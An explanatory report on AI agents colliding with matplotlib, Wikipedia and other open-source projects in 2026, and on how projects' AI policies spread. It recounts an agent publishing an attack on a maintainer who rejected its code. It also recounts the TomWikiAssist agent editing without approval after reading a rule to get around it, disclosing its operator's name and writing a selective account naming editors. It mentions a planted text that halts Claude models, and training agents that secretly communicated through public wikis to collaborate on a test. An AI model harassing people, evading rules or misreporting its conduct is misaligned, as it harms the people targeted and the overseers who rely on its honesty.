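Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. The difference matters more to a project deciding how to treat agents. If the operator ordered the attack, the remedy is to deter operators, but if the agent acted alone, any maintainer who turns an agent away runs some risk of the same response, even when its operator means no harm.

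### The call for traceable operators

For six days, Shambaugh could complain only to the agent. He publicly asked its operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and to prove ownership by posting a code through one of the agent's accounts. In the third post on The Shamblog, he called for policy on AI identification, operator liability and tracing agents to their owners, and said platforms should have a duty to enforce it.

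English-language Wikipedia has long had a similar rule that a bot's user page must name its operator. The matplotlib case shows why that is useful. The project could close a pull request and lock a discussion, but it could not control what the agent published on its own website. Rathbun became inactive on GitHub only after Shambaugh had asked its operator to shut it down. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, which left the agent's posts available to other agents as well as to people. This is relevant to TomWikiAssist, an agent that Wikipedia blocked in March.

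Traceability works only if people can recognise an agent as one. Rathbun said it was an agent, so Shambaugh could close its pull request at a glance. An operator who mainly wants code accepted might decide that the next agent shouldn't disclose this. Platforms could instead identify the owner of every account, but that would burden the many human contributors who work under pseudonyms.

### What changed at matplotlib

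The agent attacked Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, for enforcing the project's existing policy on generative AI. The policy came before the attack, whereas in the more familiar pattern a scandal leads to a rule. As early as 12 February, *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (Larson, 2026) noted that matplotlib published a clear policy and that Shambaugh had acted under it.

It may have led to a stricter one. Successive versions of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* differ as follows:

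| Version of the guide | AI-written comments | AI-assisted code | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 3.10.1 | "Be wary" of posting them | Contributors must understand it and explain why it is right | Not mentioned |
| Copy stored in November 2025 | Forbidden | The same, and maintainers may reject low-value work | Not mentioned |
| Text quoted on 23 February 2026 | Forbidden | As in November | May not post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests |
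| Release 3.11.0, June 2026 | Help with translation and proofreading allowed | Contributors must understand it and be able to solve the problem without AI | May not open issues or pull requests, or comment |

The ban on agents first appears in the third of these texts, which Golin (2026) quoted when proposing that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt matplotlib's policy. Matplotlib may have added the ban in the weeks before the pull request or in the thirteen days after it. Shambaugh described a policy requiring a human in the loop for all new code, which fits the earlier period, but he didn't quote the text. Even the November version gave him reasonable grounds to close the pull request, since matplotlib already expected contributors to add something from their "personal competency" and to be able to explain their changes.

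There is stronger evidence that the incident influenced the later changes. In its guide for version 3.11.0, released on 11 June, Matplotlib (2026) reserves good first issues for newcomers with a genuine interest in the project and warns that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for these issues. Earlier versions described them only as particularly suitable for new contributors. The new passage gives almost the same reason that Hoffmann and Shambaugh gave the agent in February, so the dispute most likely prompted it, although the guide does not mention Rathbun.

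Matplotlib had already begun tightening its AI rules before the attack, moving from advising caution about AI-written comments to forbidding them, though no known scandal had prompted the change. The project did not ban AI altogether after the attack. The June guide describes AI tools as potentially helpful and lists acceptable uses, such as understanding existing code and getting ideas for a solution. It also adds a section to the pull request form where contributors state whether and how they used AI.

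It is hard to tell whether the new text has kept agents away, because matplotlib has not published counts of agents' pull requests from before and after the change. The text is clearer, but it can only deter an agent or operator who reads it before sending code. In its apology, Rathbun promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing".

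## March 2026: a blocked agent on Wikipedia, and whether the behaviour was copied

A month after the matplotlib dispute, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia blocked an agent that had been writing articles under the username TomWikiAssist. This agent also wrote about its rejection on its blog. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, operated the agent and used it as a personal assistant for research and scheduling. It was built on Anthropic's model Claude and signed its posts "tom".

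### From the first edits to the block

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest chronology of the case, dates the account's first edits to the first week of March 2026. The agent later wrote that it had been editing "for weeks", which is probably wrong. It edited pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones, including an article on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future. The Wikipedian judged that article a competent summary that could get past a casual reviewer but not an expert.

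Volunteers review every new Wikipedia article, and on 6 March they recognised the agent's writing as machine-made. The next day an editor left a standard warning about chatbot text on the account's talk page, where other users can leave messages. In *Being Flagged* (Tom, 2026), the agent called the warning reasonable. It claimed to check its citations against databases of academic papers, but mentioned that another editor had found citation errors in one article. It also admitted getting some years wrong. By its account, the editor who left the warning had not checked the citations.

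The agent added a notice to its user page only after this warning. The notice said that an AI agent ran the account. Nobody had demanded it, but Tom conceded that it should have been there from the start. The notice made the editors' decision easy, because Wikipedia requires approval for bots and this one had none.

One editor posted a text designed to make Claude models stop responding, and the agent stopped posting. An administrator with the username Chaotic Enby then blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

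The agent apparently knew about the approval requirement. In *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (Tom, 2026), it explained that it had read the requirement as covering bot accounts but not ordinary user accounts, which let it avoid a slow procedure. "The confidence came from needing the answer to be that," it wrote. A language model can make up such an explanation afterwards, so this is not a reliable record. If it is accurate, the agent had read the rules and found a way around them.

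### The conduct complaint and the blog posts

Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages. A few days after the block, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's talk page what it was for, and whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself. The agent answered that Jacobs had set a general direction and that it had picked the articles. He had not reviewed its edits before they went live.

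The agent also gave Jacobs's name, which put the editors in an awkward position. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and the editors could not tell whether the name was correct or who was responsible for disclosing it.

An editor posted the trigger text again, but it had no effect. The same editor later searched the public history of the agent's code and, according to The Wikipedian, found evidence that Jacobs, the operator, had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, Jacobs was paying attention to the agent during the dispute.

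The agent next wrote a formal complaint on its talk page, citing three Wikipedia policies. It argued that an editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker" (an insult for robots), that the trigger text was harassment, and that asking for its operator's identity was an attack on a private person. The block kept it from taking the complaint to the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. Instead, an administrator removed its access to the talk page.

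On 12 March the agent published *The Interrogation* (Tom, 2026) on its blog. The post calls the block fair but complains that afterwards editors hardly discussed the edits and repeatedly asked who was behind the account. It names Chaotic Enby and the editor who posted the trigger text. It does not mention the conduct complaint, so a reader would think the agent had lost its talk page merely for answering questions.

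The agent also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the trigger text, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). Another agent replied with sympathetic advice.

Other news outlets picked up the story on 30 March, after 404 Media published *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. By then Wikipedia had a new rule on AI text, and it was easy to confuse the rule with the block. Gizmodo, for example, first explains that the agent did not qualify for either of the rule's exceptions, and only later says that editors had blocked it before the rule existed.

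### Jacobs's objections and the editors' reasons

Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important material and that he thought the agent could do "a decent job of adding it". According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. He called the ban an overreaction. He described the editors to Nieman Lab as "quite disoriented and terrified", as quoted in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

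According to the agent, Jacobs thought Wikipedia should judge accounts on the quality of their edits, and he would not have stopped the agent from editing without approval. This position is close to Rathbun's demand that matplotlib judge the code and not the coder. Both have the same weakness, because a volunteer has to do the judging, and checking an article on AI safety properly means reading its sources.

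Jacobs had a better case when he objected to the trigger text. It works only on certain models, and an operator can disable it, as Jacobs apparently did. Strangers also used planted text against Rathbun, and a community that adopts the technique, even for good reasons, makes it harder to object when others misuse it. Wikipedia did not need the trigger text, because an administrator could block the account and close its talk page, and eventually did both.

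Jacobs also objected to the editors' efforts to identify him. The editors had good reason to want a responsible person to talk to, and the bot policy requires approved bots to name their operators for that reason, but a Wikipedia username is enough. According to the agent, one editor went further, asking for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts and then emailing the account to ask whether Jacobs was reading.

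Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. Another replied that this should not change Wikipedia's response, since a person pretending to be an agent would cause the same problems. The block did not depend on the answer, because an account that claims to be an unapproved bot is either breaking the bot policy or lying to other editors.

### From the November guideline to the rule of 20 March

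Wikipedia already had rules on AI text when the agent arrived. In August 2025 the English edition gave editors a fast way to delete articles that a language model had apparently written. On 24 November it adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), that models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 by an organisation that trains new editors, reports that Wikipedia also prohibited generative AI in talk page discussions. The agent's new articles therefore broke a rule more than three months old, and its conduct complaint broke another.

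Wikipedia's November guideline on writing articles with large language models was only a few sentences long, and its summary at the time was "Don't do it." It did not cover using a model to rewrite or extend an existing article, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

In mid-February, editors began a discussion titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general forum. By late March, more than 36 people had written over 140 comments. One editor thought AI was already destroying the project. Some argued that Wikipedia's existing rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others pointed out that the rule was designed for accounts that edit very fast or in bulk, but an agent can work at a person's pace, as TomWikiAssist soon did.

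The discussion began about two weeks before TomWikiAssist's first edits, so the agent did not prompt it. The matplotlib story had just gone viral and may have prompted it, but The Wikipedian's account of the discussion does not mention that story.

Chaotic Enby, the administrator who had blocked the agent, proposed the broader rule. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) gives the proposer's name as Ilyas Lebleu. In a statement quoted by Vucense, the proposer said that earlier proposals for a complete policy on language models had failed because they took on too many complicated questions at once. The new proposal covered only article text.

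Editors approved it on 20 March. The vote was 40 to 2 according to Quartz, which credits 404 Media and The Verge, or 44 to 2 according to Vucense. The 40 to 2 figure has better sources, though they may all be repeating a single count. By either count, at least 95 percent were in favour.

Since the vote, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited the use of these models "to generate or rewrite article content", because the results often break Wikipedia's core content policies. It has two exceptions:

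- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, provided that the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions into English, under a separate guideline. Quartz reports that they must know the original language well.

Within a week, editors tightened the first exception, which had allowed "refinements". The version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), from 27 March, allows only "basic copyedits".

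Under the guideline, editors also should not punish anyone for writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. They should consider whether the text follows the content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. Unlike the policy that set off Stack Overflow's strike, the guideline lists other evidence to consider. An editor can check for false or unsupported statements without knowing who or what wrote them.

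The guideline doesn't mention agents. Its ban on generating article text applies equally to an unattended program and to a person who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT. An agent that edits by itself also needs approval under the older bot policy. Lebleu told Adair that the rule was meant to address problems with both people and agents, and that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", causing far more disruption than a human editor could, even with a language model.

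Hannah Clover, an editor and former Wikimedian of the Year, told Adair that the community had disapproved of AI text for a while and that it was good to make this official. David Lovett, an editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, said the rule was not strict enough.

### Whether the agent caused the rule

The rule came two weeks after editors exposed the agent. The person who proposed the rule had blocked the agent and spoke about agents when explaining the rule, so the case very likely influenced the argument for it.

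However, the main idea was older. The November guideline already banned part of what the new rule banned, and editors had tried and failed to agree on something broader. Beutler Ink's newsletter flatly denies that the agent was the reason for the rule, though it predicts that people will remember it that way because of the timing. The denial is probably right, because editors could block the agent without the new rule, and such a lopsided vote suggests most had made up their minds before March. At most, the agent made the change seem more urgent, which fits Birkland's later view that events speed up existing trends.

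### Two agents with blogs

Rathbun attacked Shambaugh on its blog in February, and a month later TomWikiAssist complained about Wikipedia's editors on its own blog. Jacobs may have been copying a famous stunt, or TomWikiAssist may have imitated what it had read about Rathbun. Both agents may simply have had similar software and a habit of blogging. Reporters may also have gone looking for a second case and treated the two as a pattern.

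The evidence fairly strongly favours similar software and a habit of blogging as the explanation. There is some evidence that Jacobs encouraged the posts, but very little that he or the agent was copying Rathbun.

| | MJ Rathbun | TomWikiAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenClaw | NanoClaw, according to its own posts (The Wikipedian gives OpenClaw) |
| Model | Several, from different companies | Claude |
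| Blog | Operator told it to blog often | 42 posts listed by 17 March |
| View of the rejection | Discrimination | Fair |
| Main complaint | A maintainer's motives and record | Editors' questions and the trigger text |
| Operator's account of the posts | Denies ordering the attack | "Might have suggested" writing about it |

The blog's index, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant), lists 42 posts by 17 March, and only about five are about the trouble on Wikipedia. The rest have titles such as "Spam Patterns on Moltbook" and "The Message Urgency Problem". Thirty-six of the posts came after one dated 6 March, or about three a day. An agent that published this much was very likely to write about being blocked, whether or not another agent had done something similar.

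Other operators were setting up agents in the same way. The blogger behind brennan.day told an agent to write as much as it liked on Moltbook and on its own blog, just to see what would happen, and the results were neither new nor surprising.

### What Jacobs and his agent knew about the first case

The two cases are connected, because the second agent's first blog post was about the first agent. On 14 February, Tom (2026) reported that Jacobs had asked what it would do if someone closed one of its pull requests because it wasn't human. Tom discussed the matplotlib dispute at length and condemned Rathbun's article as revenge that would make other projects more likely to ban AI. Tom thought it should accept the decision, ask for feedback and contribute to projects that welcomed AI.

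The same post sets out safeguards: every draft would wait 24 to 48 hours, Jacobs would review anything that named a particular person, and only a human could publish. *Tom's Blog* (tom-assistant), the page that describes the blog's workflow, cites the matplotlib case to explain the delay. These rules make a plan to repeat Rathbun's stunt unlikely.

According to *Behavioral Circuit Breakers for AI Agents* (Tom, 2026), Jacobs had removed the delay by 6 March because he trusted the agent's judgement, although the blog's front page still advertised it eleven days later. The remaining safeguard was a list of questions for the agent to ask itself before publishing, including whether the post named anyone and whether it was a reaction to something very recent. The agent admitted that this safeguard depended on it remembering to ask them.

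*The Interrogation* appeared the following week and named two editors. If the rule about names was still in force, Jacobs read the post before it was published, and if the rule that only humans could publish was in force, he put it online himself. If neither rule still applied, the agent had lost the safeguards designed for this situation. Like the line in Rathbun's personality file about not being an asshole, a promise in a blog post does not bind an agent.

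Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* overstated this by reporting as fact that a person had directed the protests. Jacobs's statement is believable, because it makes his agent look less remarkable and he had little to gain by inventing it. But suggesting that an agent write about an experience is different from telling it to protest, and at three posts a day the agent would probably have written about the subject anyway.

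Jacobs was slow to seek publicity, if he wanted it. The Wikipedian contacted someone it believed to be the operator but had received no answer by the time it published, and 404 Media's article came 18 days after *The Interrogation*. He later gave interviews, and the headline of one, listed by Duke's Sanford School, quotes him as "surprised how upset some people got". The delay doesn't rule out a stunt, but an operator trying to repeat Rathbun's success would probably have answered the first enquiry.

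### Whether the agent imitated what it had read

A language model can learn about an event from its training data or from something it reads while running. The Wikipedia agent's model is very unlikely to have learned about the earlier incident in training. Companies normally stop collecting text months before they release a model, and this one would have needed to be trained on articles from mid-February and be in use by early March. Older stories about resentful robots may have influenced both agents, but that would be a shared influence rather than one agent copying the other.

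The agent certainly read about Rathbun while it was running, since it wrote about the case. Shambaugh had worried in The Shamblog about what another agent would think of the article attacking him. Encouragingly, this agent disapproved of the attack, at least in February.

The later posts do not read like imitations either. One lesson Rathbun drew from its dispute was to fight back rather than accept discrimination quietly. After the block, Jacobs's agent wrote that it had been too ready to accept a convenient reading of the rules. Its conduct complaint was more combative but relied on Wikipedia's own policies and procedures. Nothing in the reports suggests that it did anything like Rathbun's search through a maintainer's past work for evidence of hypocrisy.

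Moltbook is the most obvious place where one agent could have picked up habits from the other, because both spent time there. It is a site like Reddit where agents write the posts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a developer had an OpenClaw agent build it, and that less than a week later it had more than 1.5 million registered agents but only 100,000 messages, so most of the agents can't have posted anything. Meta later bought the site.

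On 30 January, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) introduced the site to many programmers. The New York Times later reported that Willison was entertained to see the bots get one another to imitate the machines of old science fiction. Agents can clearly influence one another's style within a conversation. In its post on safeguards, Jacobs's agent also used an example from Moltbook, where another agent had written about catching itself editing its personality file to get more engagement. The idea passed from one agent to another, but as a warning about bad behaviour rather than an example to follow.

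Moltbook is also poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. The Tsinghua estimate attributes over half the activity there to people posing as bots, and brennan.day reports that an exposed database once let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The estimate covers the whole site, so it doesn't show who was behind this agent's posts. But when several Moltbook accounts behave alike, the explanation may be that people were copying each other.

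A commenter under Shambaugh's first post about the attack wrote as the aggrieved bot, complaining of a smear campaign and adapting a line from the film *Braveheart*: "They may take our pull requests". ma.tt's *Misaligned PRs* (2026) noted the worry that humans were now pretending to be bots, but thought the comment looked genuine. The spelling mistakes and the film joke suggest that a person wrote it, or at least told an agent what to write. The comment resembles Rathbun's writing much more closely than anything Jacobs's agent published.

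Other incidents involving agents on wikis were quite different. Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent on 19 March, and it stopped without protest. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that, in September 2026, agents OpenAI was training were found to have exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis to collaborate on a test.

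### Why the second case became famous

Press coverage could not have caused the agent's posts, which were online before reporters took an interest, but it probably explains why two posts came to look like a trend. After the matplotlib story, reporters could easily recognise and sell a story about an agent complaining of its rejection, while an agent that stopped quietly gave them little to write about.

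Before its trouble on Wikipedia, the agent had contributed to Chessguessr, a software project, and then published a post on its own blog with "What I Got Wrong" in the title. This was also an agent writing about a contribution that had gone badly, but it blamed itself, and the press passed over the story, which did not spread.

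## February to November 2026: how rules spread between open-source projects

Wikipedia's editors settled their rule on AI text with one vote, but open-source projects have no shared forum for such a vote. Each project writes its own rules, and hundreds had done so by autumn 2026. Few of these rules ban AI altogether, and many share wording with those of other projects. They cite the number of poor contributions as a problem much more often than anything a particular agent did.

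### Counting the policies

Hora and colleagues published the largest of several counts of projects with AI policies in September 2026. They searched the 2,000 active GitHub projects with the most stars from users, looking for dedicated files such as AI_POLICY.md and for rules on AI in contribution guides and in the files that instruct coding agents. After removing false hits, such as projects that are merely about AI, they had 245 projects with a policy, or about 12 percent. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and Zig, and classified all 281 policies by hand.

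Of these policies, 234 (83.3 percent) permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 42 (14.9 percent) forbid it. The other five give no guidance on code. Only 15 forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Permission usually comes with conditions: 189 policies require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and understanding the work, and 137 require disclosure.

Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. Seventy-eight policies ban AI-written comments and discussion, while 39 permit them, and some of the 78 projects with bans accept AI-written code. Many maintainers probably share Stenberg's complaint at curl about talking to "a proxy for a bot".

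The researchers also found 188 measures against AI slop in the policies. In 91 cases maintainers warn that they will close poor pull requests with little or no review, in 39 they threaten to ban or block the sender, and in 26 they refuse autonomous agents. Rarer measures include restrictions on newcomers (9), a cap on pull requests (3) and public denunciation (3). The figure of 26 understates how many projects exclude unattended agents, because rules that require a person to understand the code also exclude such agents.

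Other collections give similar proportions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, had earlier found 118 policies among the 1,000 most popular projects. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the rules of 67 prominent projects as they stood in February. The catalogue on the website Open Source Says No, to which anyone can suggest additions, listed 221 projects in late November.

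| Collection | Size | Accept AI, usually with conditions | Ban or discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 118 | 78% | 22% |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | 79% | 21% |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 | 83% | 15% |
| Open Source Says No | 221 | 89% | 11% |

The four collections in the table used different samples and categories, so they do not show that projects became more relaxed. Hora and Robbes, for example, counted Mastodon, a social network, as discouraging AI because its maintainers "generally do not encourage" it, which is weaker than a ban. Hora and colleagues conclude only that there is no sign of a move towards restriction, which seems right.

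Individual projects have both loosened and tightened their rules. The maintainers of NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, lifted their ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for coding agents instead. Meilisearch, a search engine, had a disclosure rule when Hora and colleagues recorded it, but by 11 November its maintainers were refusing all AI-generated content from outsiders.

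### Why bans look commoner than they are

Most popular projects have no written rule on AI, and nobody reports on a project for not having one. If all 42 bans on AI code were in the 2,000 most popular projects, about 2 percent of those projects would ban it. The true share is lower, because Zig and some of the other projects with bans were among the 36 added to those 2,000.

Catalogues make the imbalance worse. The front page of Open Source Says No shows only bans, 22 of them on 11 November. Other policies appear only in the full list, which in late November had 191 restrictions and 6 permissions alongside 24 bans. The Slopfree Software Index also collects projects that refuse AI. Both help people find software written without AI, but they are poor guides to what most maintainers want.

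The word "ban" also covers rules of very different strictness. The catalogue labels both stb, a set of small code libraries, and pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, as "Banned". The maintainers of stb refuse even bug reports that AI has reviewed, while pdfcpu's maintainers refuse only work "created substantially by AI tools". Yang and colleagues found that 43 percent of the projects that accept AI under special conditions also exclude some kind of AI material, such as unverified security reports. Counting those exclusions as bans would make the total much higher.

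### When the projects wrote their rules

Among the 10,000 most popular projects, Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, eight from 2025 and 84 from 2026. The rules may have been a response to the incidents of February and March, but these figures alone don't establish that.

However, most projects keep their AI rules in a general contribution guide, and a new dedicated file may only contain an existing rule that was moved. One commit message in the study reads "move AI contribution policy to AI_POLICY.md". In Yang and colleagues' sample, the median date of adoption was November 2025, three months before Rathbun attacked Shambaugh. The sample leans towards early adopters because it ends in February 2026, but it shows that many prominent projects already had rules by then. Annual totals cannot show whether adoption rose suddenly after 10 February, which would point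 to the attack as a cause.

### Copied sentences

Gentoo's and NetBSD's bans of 2024 had almost no wording in common. By 2026 whole sentences were turning up in more than one project's rules, as quotations in the two studies by Hora and the catalogue show:

| Project | Also in the rules of | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| gh-dash | Zig | "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose" |
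| ArchiveTune | yt-dlp | "strictly forbids the usage of LLMs, agents, or any other AI tools" |
| Veloren | NetBSD | "presumed to be tainted" |
| RustPython | Ghostty | "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed" |
| rust-analyzer | uv | "Due to the foundational nature of our projects" |
| Biome | Spec Kit | "If you are using any kind of AI assistance to contribute" |
| attrs | requests | "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw" |
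| plate | OpenClaw | "AI PRs are first-class citizens here" |

The projects' rules share sentences that nobody would arrive at independently, but it is harder to establish which project copied which. Veloren, a video game, very likely took its wording from NetBSD, whose developers had a rule on "tainted code" before language models. The widely used Python libraries attrs and requests might have copied from each other or from a third text.

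Permissive rules spread the same way as bans. The text editor project plate uses the words of OpenClaw's policy to welcome AI pull requests. Spec Kit and Agent Skills share most of a passage encouraging contributors to use AI. Projects seem to look for a text that fits what they already want, rather than adopting a ban because a neighbouring project has one.

Yang and colleagues' method gives further evidence that maintainers read one another's rules. They began with 37 projects and looked at the commits and discussions in which maintainers had written or changed each rule. They found 30 more cases, nearly half the final collection, by following links from those pages. A link doesn't prove copying, since a maintainer may cite a policy in order to reject it.

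Lists of policies also helped rules spread. On 26 February 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk published *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a directory that links to each project's policy. In an update that evening, RedMonk recommended a similar list by Melissa Weber Mendonça and thanked Shambaugh, among others, for pointing out missing projects. Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked two weeks earlier, was now helping other maintainers find rules they could use. An incident could help spread rules in this way even if no project mentioned it.

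This copying has produced clusters of similar rules but no common standard. According to the newsletter We ❤️ Open Source, projects are converging on a single label that contributors add to a commit message to declare AI use, but Hora and colleagues found no such convention. RustPython asks for "Assisted-by" and rejects "Co-authored-by", Apache Kafka accepts "Co-authored-by", and the maintainers of requests tell people to delete any label that credits an AI as co-author.

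### Rules that name OpenClaw

Besides attrs, requests and Starship, at least two AI projects name OpenClaw in their rules. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and record in its memory that llama.cpp is off its list of targets. If an OpenClaw agent obeyed, its memory files could keep the exclusion for later sessions. Under the rules of dspy, a toolkit for building programs on language models, a visiting agent must have its user submit the contribution instead. These instructions, like matplotlib's, work only if the agent reads them.

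Hora and colleagues quote these clauses without dates or reasons. The clauses must be later than 30 January, when OpenClaw took its name, so the attack on Shambaugh may have prompted some of them. But a maintainer who had never heard of Rathbun could also have wanted to keep OpenClaw out, because it produced a lot of ordinary unwanted work. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw told GitHub that even his own project received a "huge volume of pull requests" and had to build bots to fight spam.

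### Vouch and the lists of denounced users

Projects also began to share tools and decisions about contributors. On 7 February, three days before the matplotlib pull request, Willison (2026) drew attention to Vouch, a system by Ghostty founder Mitchell Hashimoto. Hashimoto explains in *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) that the effort of contributing no longer filters out unqualified people, so trusted people must now say whom they trust.

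A project that uses Vouch keeps a plain text file with one username on each line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow. When someone opens a pull request, a program checks whether the username is vouched for, denounced or unknown. Under the strict setting, it can close pull requests from both unknown and denounced people, while a looser setting blocks only denounced people. A maintainer can add someone by writing "vouch" in a comment.

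The strict setting protects a project much better than the other one. A denounced person can open a new account, as people banned from curl could, but under the strict setting the new account gains them nothing because it starts out unknown. Honest newcomers also start out unknown, so each has to win over a maintainer before sending any code.

Vouch can also read other projects' files, so a decision in one project can take effect in another. In the announcement, mitchellh hoped that vouching for or denouncing someone would have "ripple effects" across projects with shared values. Ghostty's policy warns that other projects may use its public list of denounced users. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a crawler that the developer rosslazer built to collect these files from all over GitHub. It scores each person, giving more weight to projects with more stars,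 and rosslazer planned to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically.

Sharing Vouch decisions between projects would save a good contributor from having to prove themselves again in each one. It would also spread mistakes, because each project decides whom to denounce and on what evidence. One maintainer's wrong guess about AI use could count against a person in other projects, where nobody knows the circumstances. Stack Exchange's moderators and managers spent a summer fighting over false accusations, even though those accusations mattered on only one network.

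So far the practice is rare. Vouch had 3,024 stars by mid-February, but stars measure interest rather than use. Only three of the measures that Hora and colleagues counted involve denouncing people. The idea was also not entirely new, as Hashimoto credited an existing system in a project called Pi.

### GitHub's new controls

Until 13 February 2026, GitHub offered only temporary limits on pull requests, and most projects that wanted to block outside ones had to use home-made bots. That day GitHub added two options, described in its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). A project can switch pull requests off completely, or let everyone read them but allow only collaborators (people with write access) to open new ones. In June, GitHub gave projects the same control over issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file, according to Visual Studio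 Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026).

GitHub also introduced a less drastic control, a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that someone who reaches the cap must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for them count towards the total, drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

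The cap makes contributors choose what they most want reviewed, and it requires no judgement about AI. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds agents, said it had "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub chose that quote for its own blog and gave no figures on whether slop declined. The cap would not have stopped Rathbun, whose dispute with matplotlib started with a single pull request. GitHub conceded that the cap does not stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, and was still exploring controls for that.

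In GitHub's *New release*, a discussion of the February settings, one user called them "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and complained that they keep newcomers out. The user wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests instead. Reliable detection would be fairer to human newcomers, but nobody has a way to do it. GitHub admitted in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and it let each project decide whether to use them.

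GitHub has a commercial interest both in hosting projects and in selling Copilot, an AI assistant that helps people produce contributions to them. Yang and colleagues quote Zig's maintainers complaining that Copilot turned users' simple bug reports into long monologues and added false information. When Zig moved to Codeberg, another host, its maintainers expected fewer violations of their AI ban.

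### The reasons maintainers gave

Hora and colleagues read the 196 commit messages behind the 92 dedicated policy files and found 31 that clearly explained what had changed. None of the 31 mentions an incident. One reads "defend against AI-slop", but most, such as "make contributing policy more strict", give no cause, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that incidents didn't drive the rules.

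Discussions are more informative, and several took place before the attack on Shambaugh. On 23 January, maflcko (2026) proposed in *doc* a warning that Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin, might close low-effort pull requests, because these seemed to be increasing. A day later, the maintainers of go-github, a code library, complained of "a large influx of extremely low-quality PRs" in *Before contributing AI slop PRs to this repo* (2026). On 27 January, OpenAI's coding tool Codex stopped accepting uninvited pull requests. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) quotes one of its maintainers, who called them a "bottleneck rather than a force multiplier".

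The later explanations are much the same. In a debate at Django, a toolkit for building websites, one participant brought up past bursts of spam-like pull requests and the work they caused (*Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators*). Even a list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude does not accept AI-assisted submissions "due to the influx of PRs".

GitHub's first settings appeared three days after the matplotlib pull request, but that is almost certainly a coincidence. Tldraw's maintainers had been waiting for such controls since January. When GitHub explained its plans that month, it cited the curl and Ghostty cases and the number of contributions, but didn't mention Rathbun. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by the time GitHub introduced the cap. These figures count accepted contributions, so they measure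 the growth in code people are producing but not how much of it is slop.

In at least one case, a single event led to demands for a ban even though no agent had misbehaved. In January Matteo Collina, who sits on the technical committee of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, submitted a change of about 19,000 lines. Collina disclosed using Anthropic's Claude Code heavily and reported having reviewed all of the code. More than 80 developers then supported a petition to keep AI-generated code out of Node.js. They worried about the code's legal status, whether anyone could review so much of it, and whether people who can pay for AI tools would gain an advantage.

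These examples are not a random sample, and a maintainer may have had Rathbun in mind without saying so. Golin's proposal that NuttX adopt matplotlib's policy, made less than two weeks after the attack, comes closest to showing that the attack led to another project's rule. Still, maintainers agreed closely on the reason, which was that they were receiving more than they could review.

### Zig's case for a ban

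Zig's maintainers also have more pull requests than they can handle, but Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind the language, argues in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* that the project has another reason to refuse AI. Reviewing a newcomer's code is a bet on the contributor, as in poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". Helping someone finish a flawed first contribution often takes longer than writing the change oneself, but the project benefits later if that person stays, learns the code and earns others' trust.

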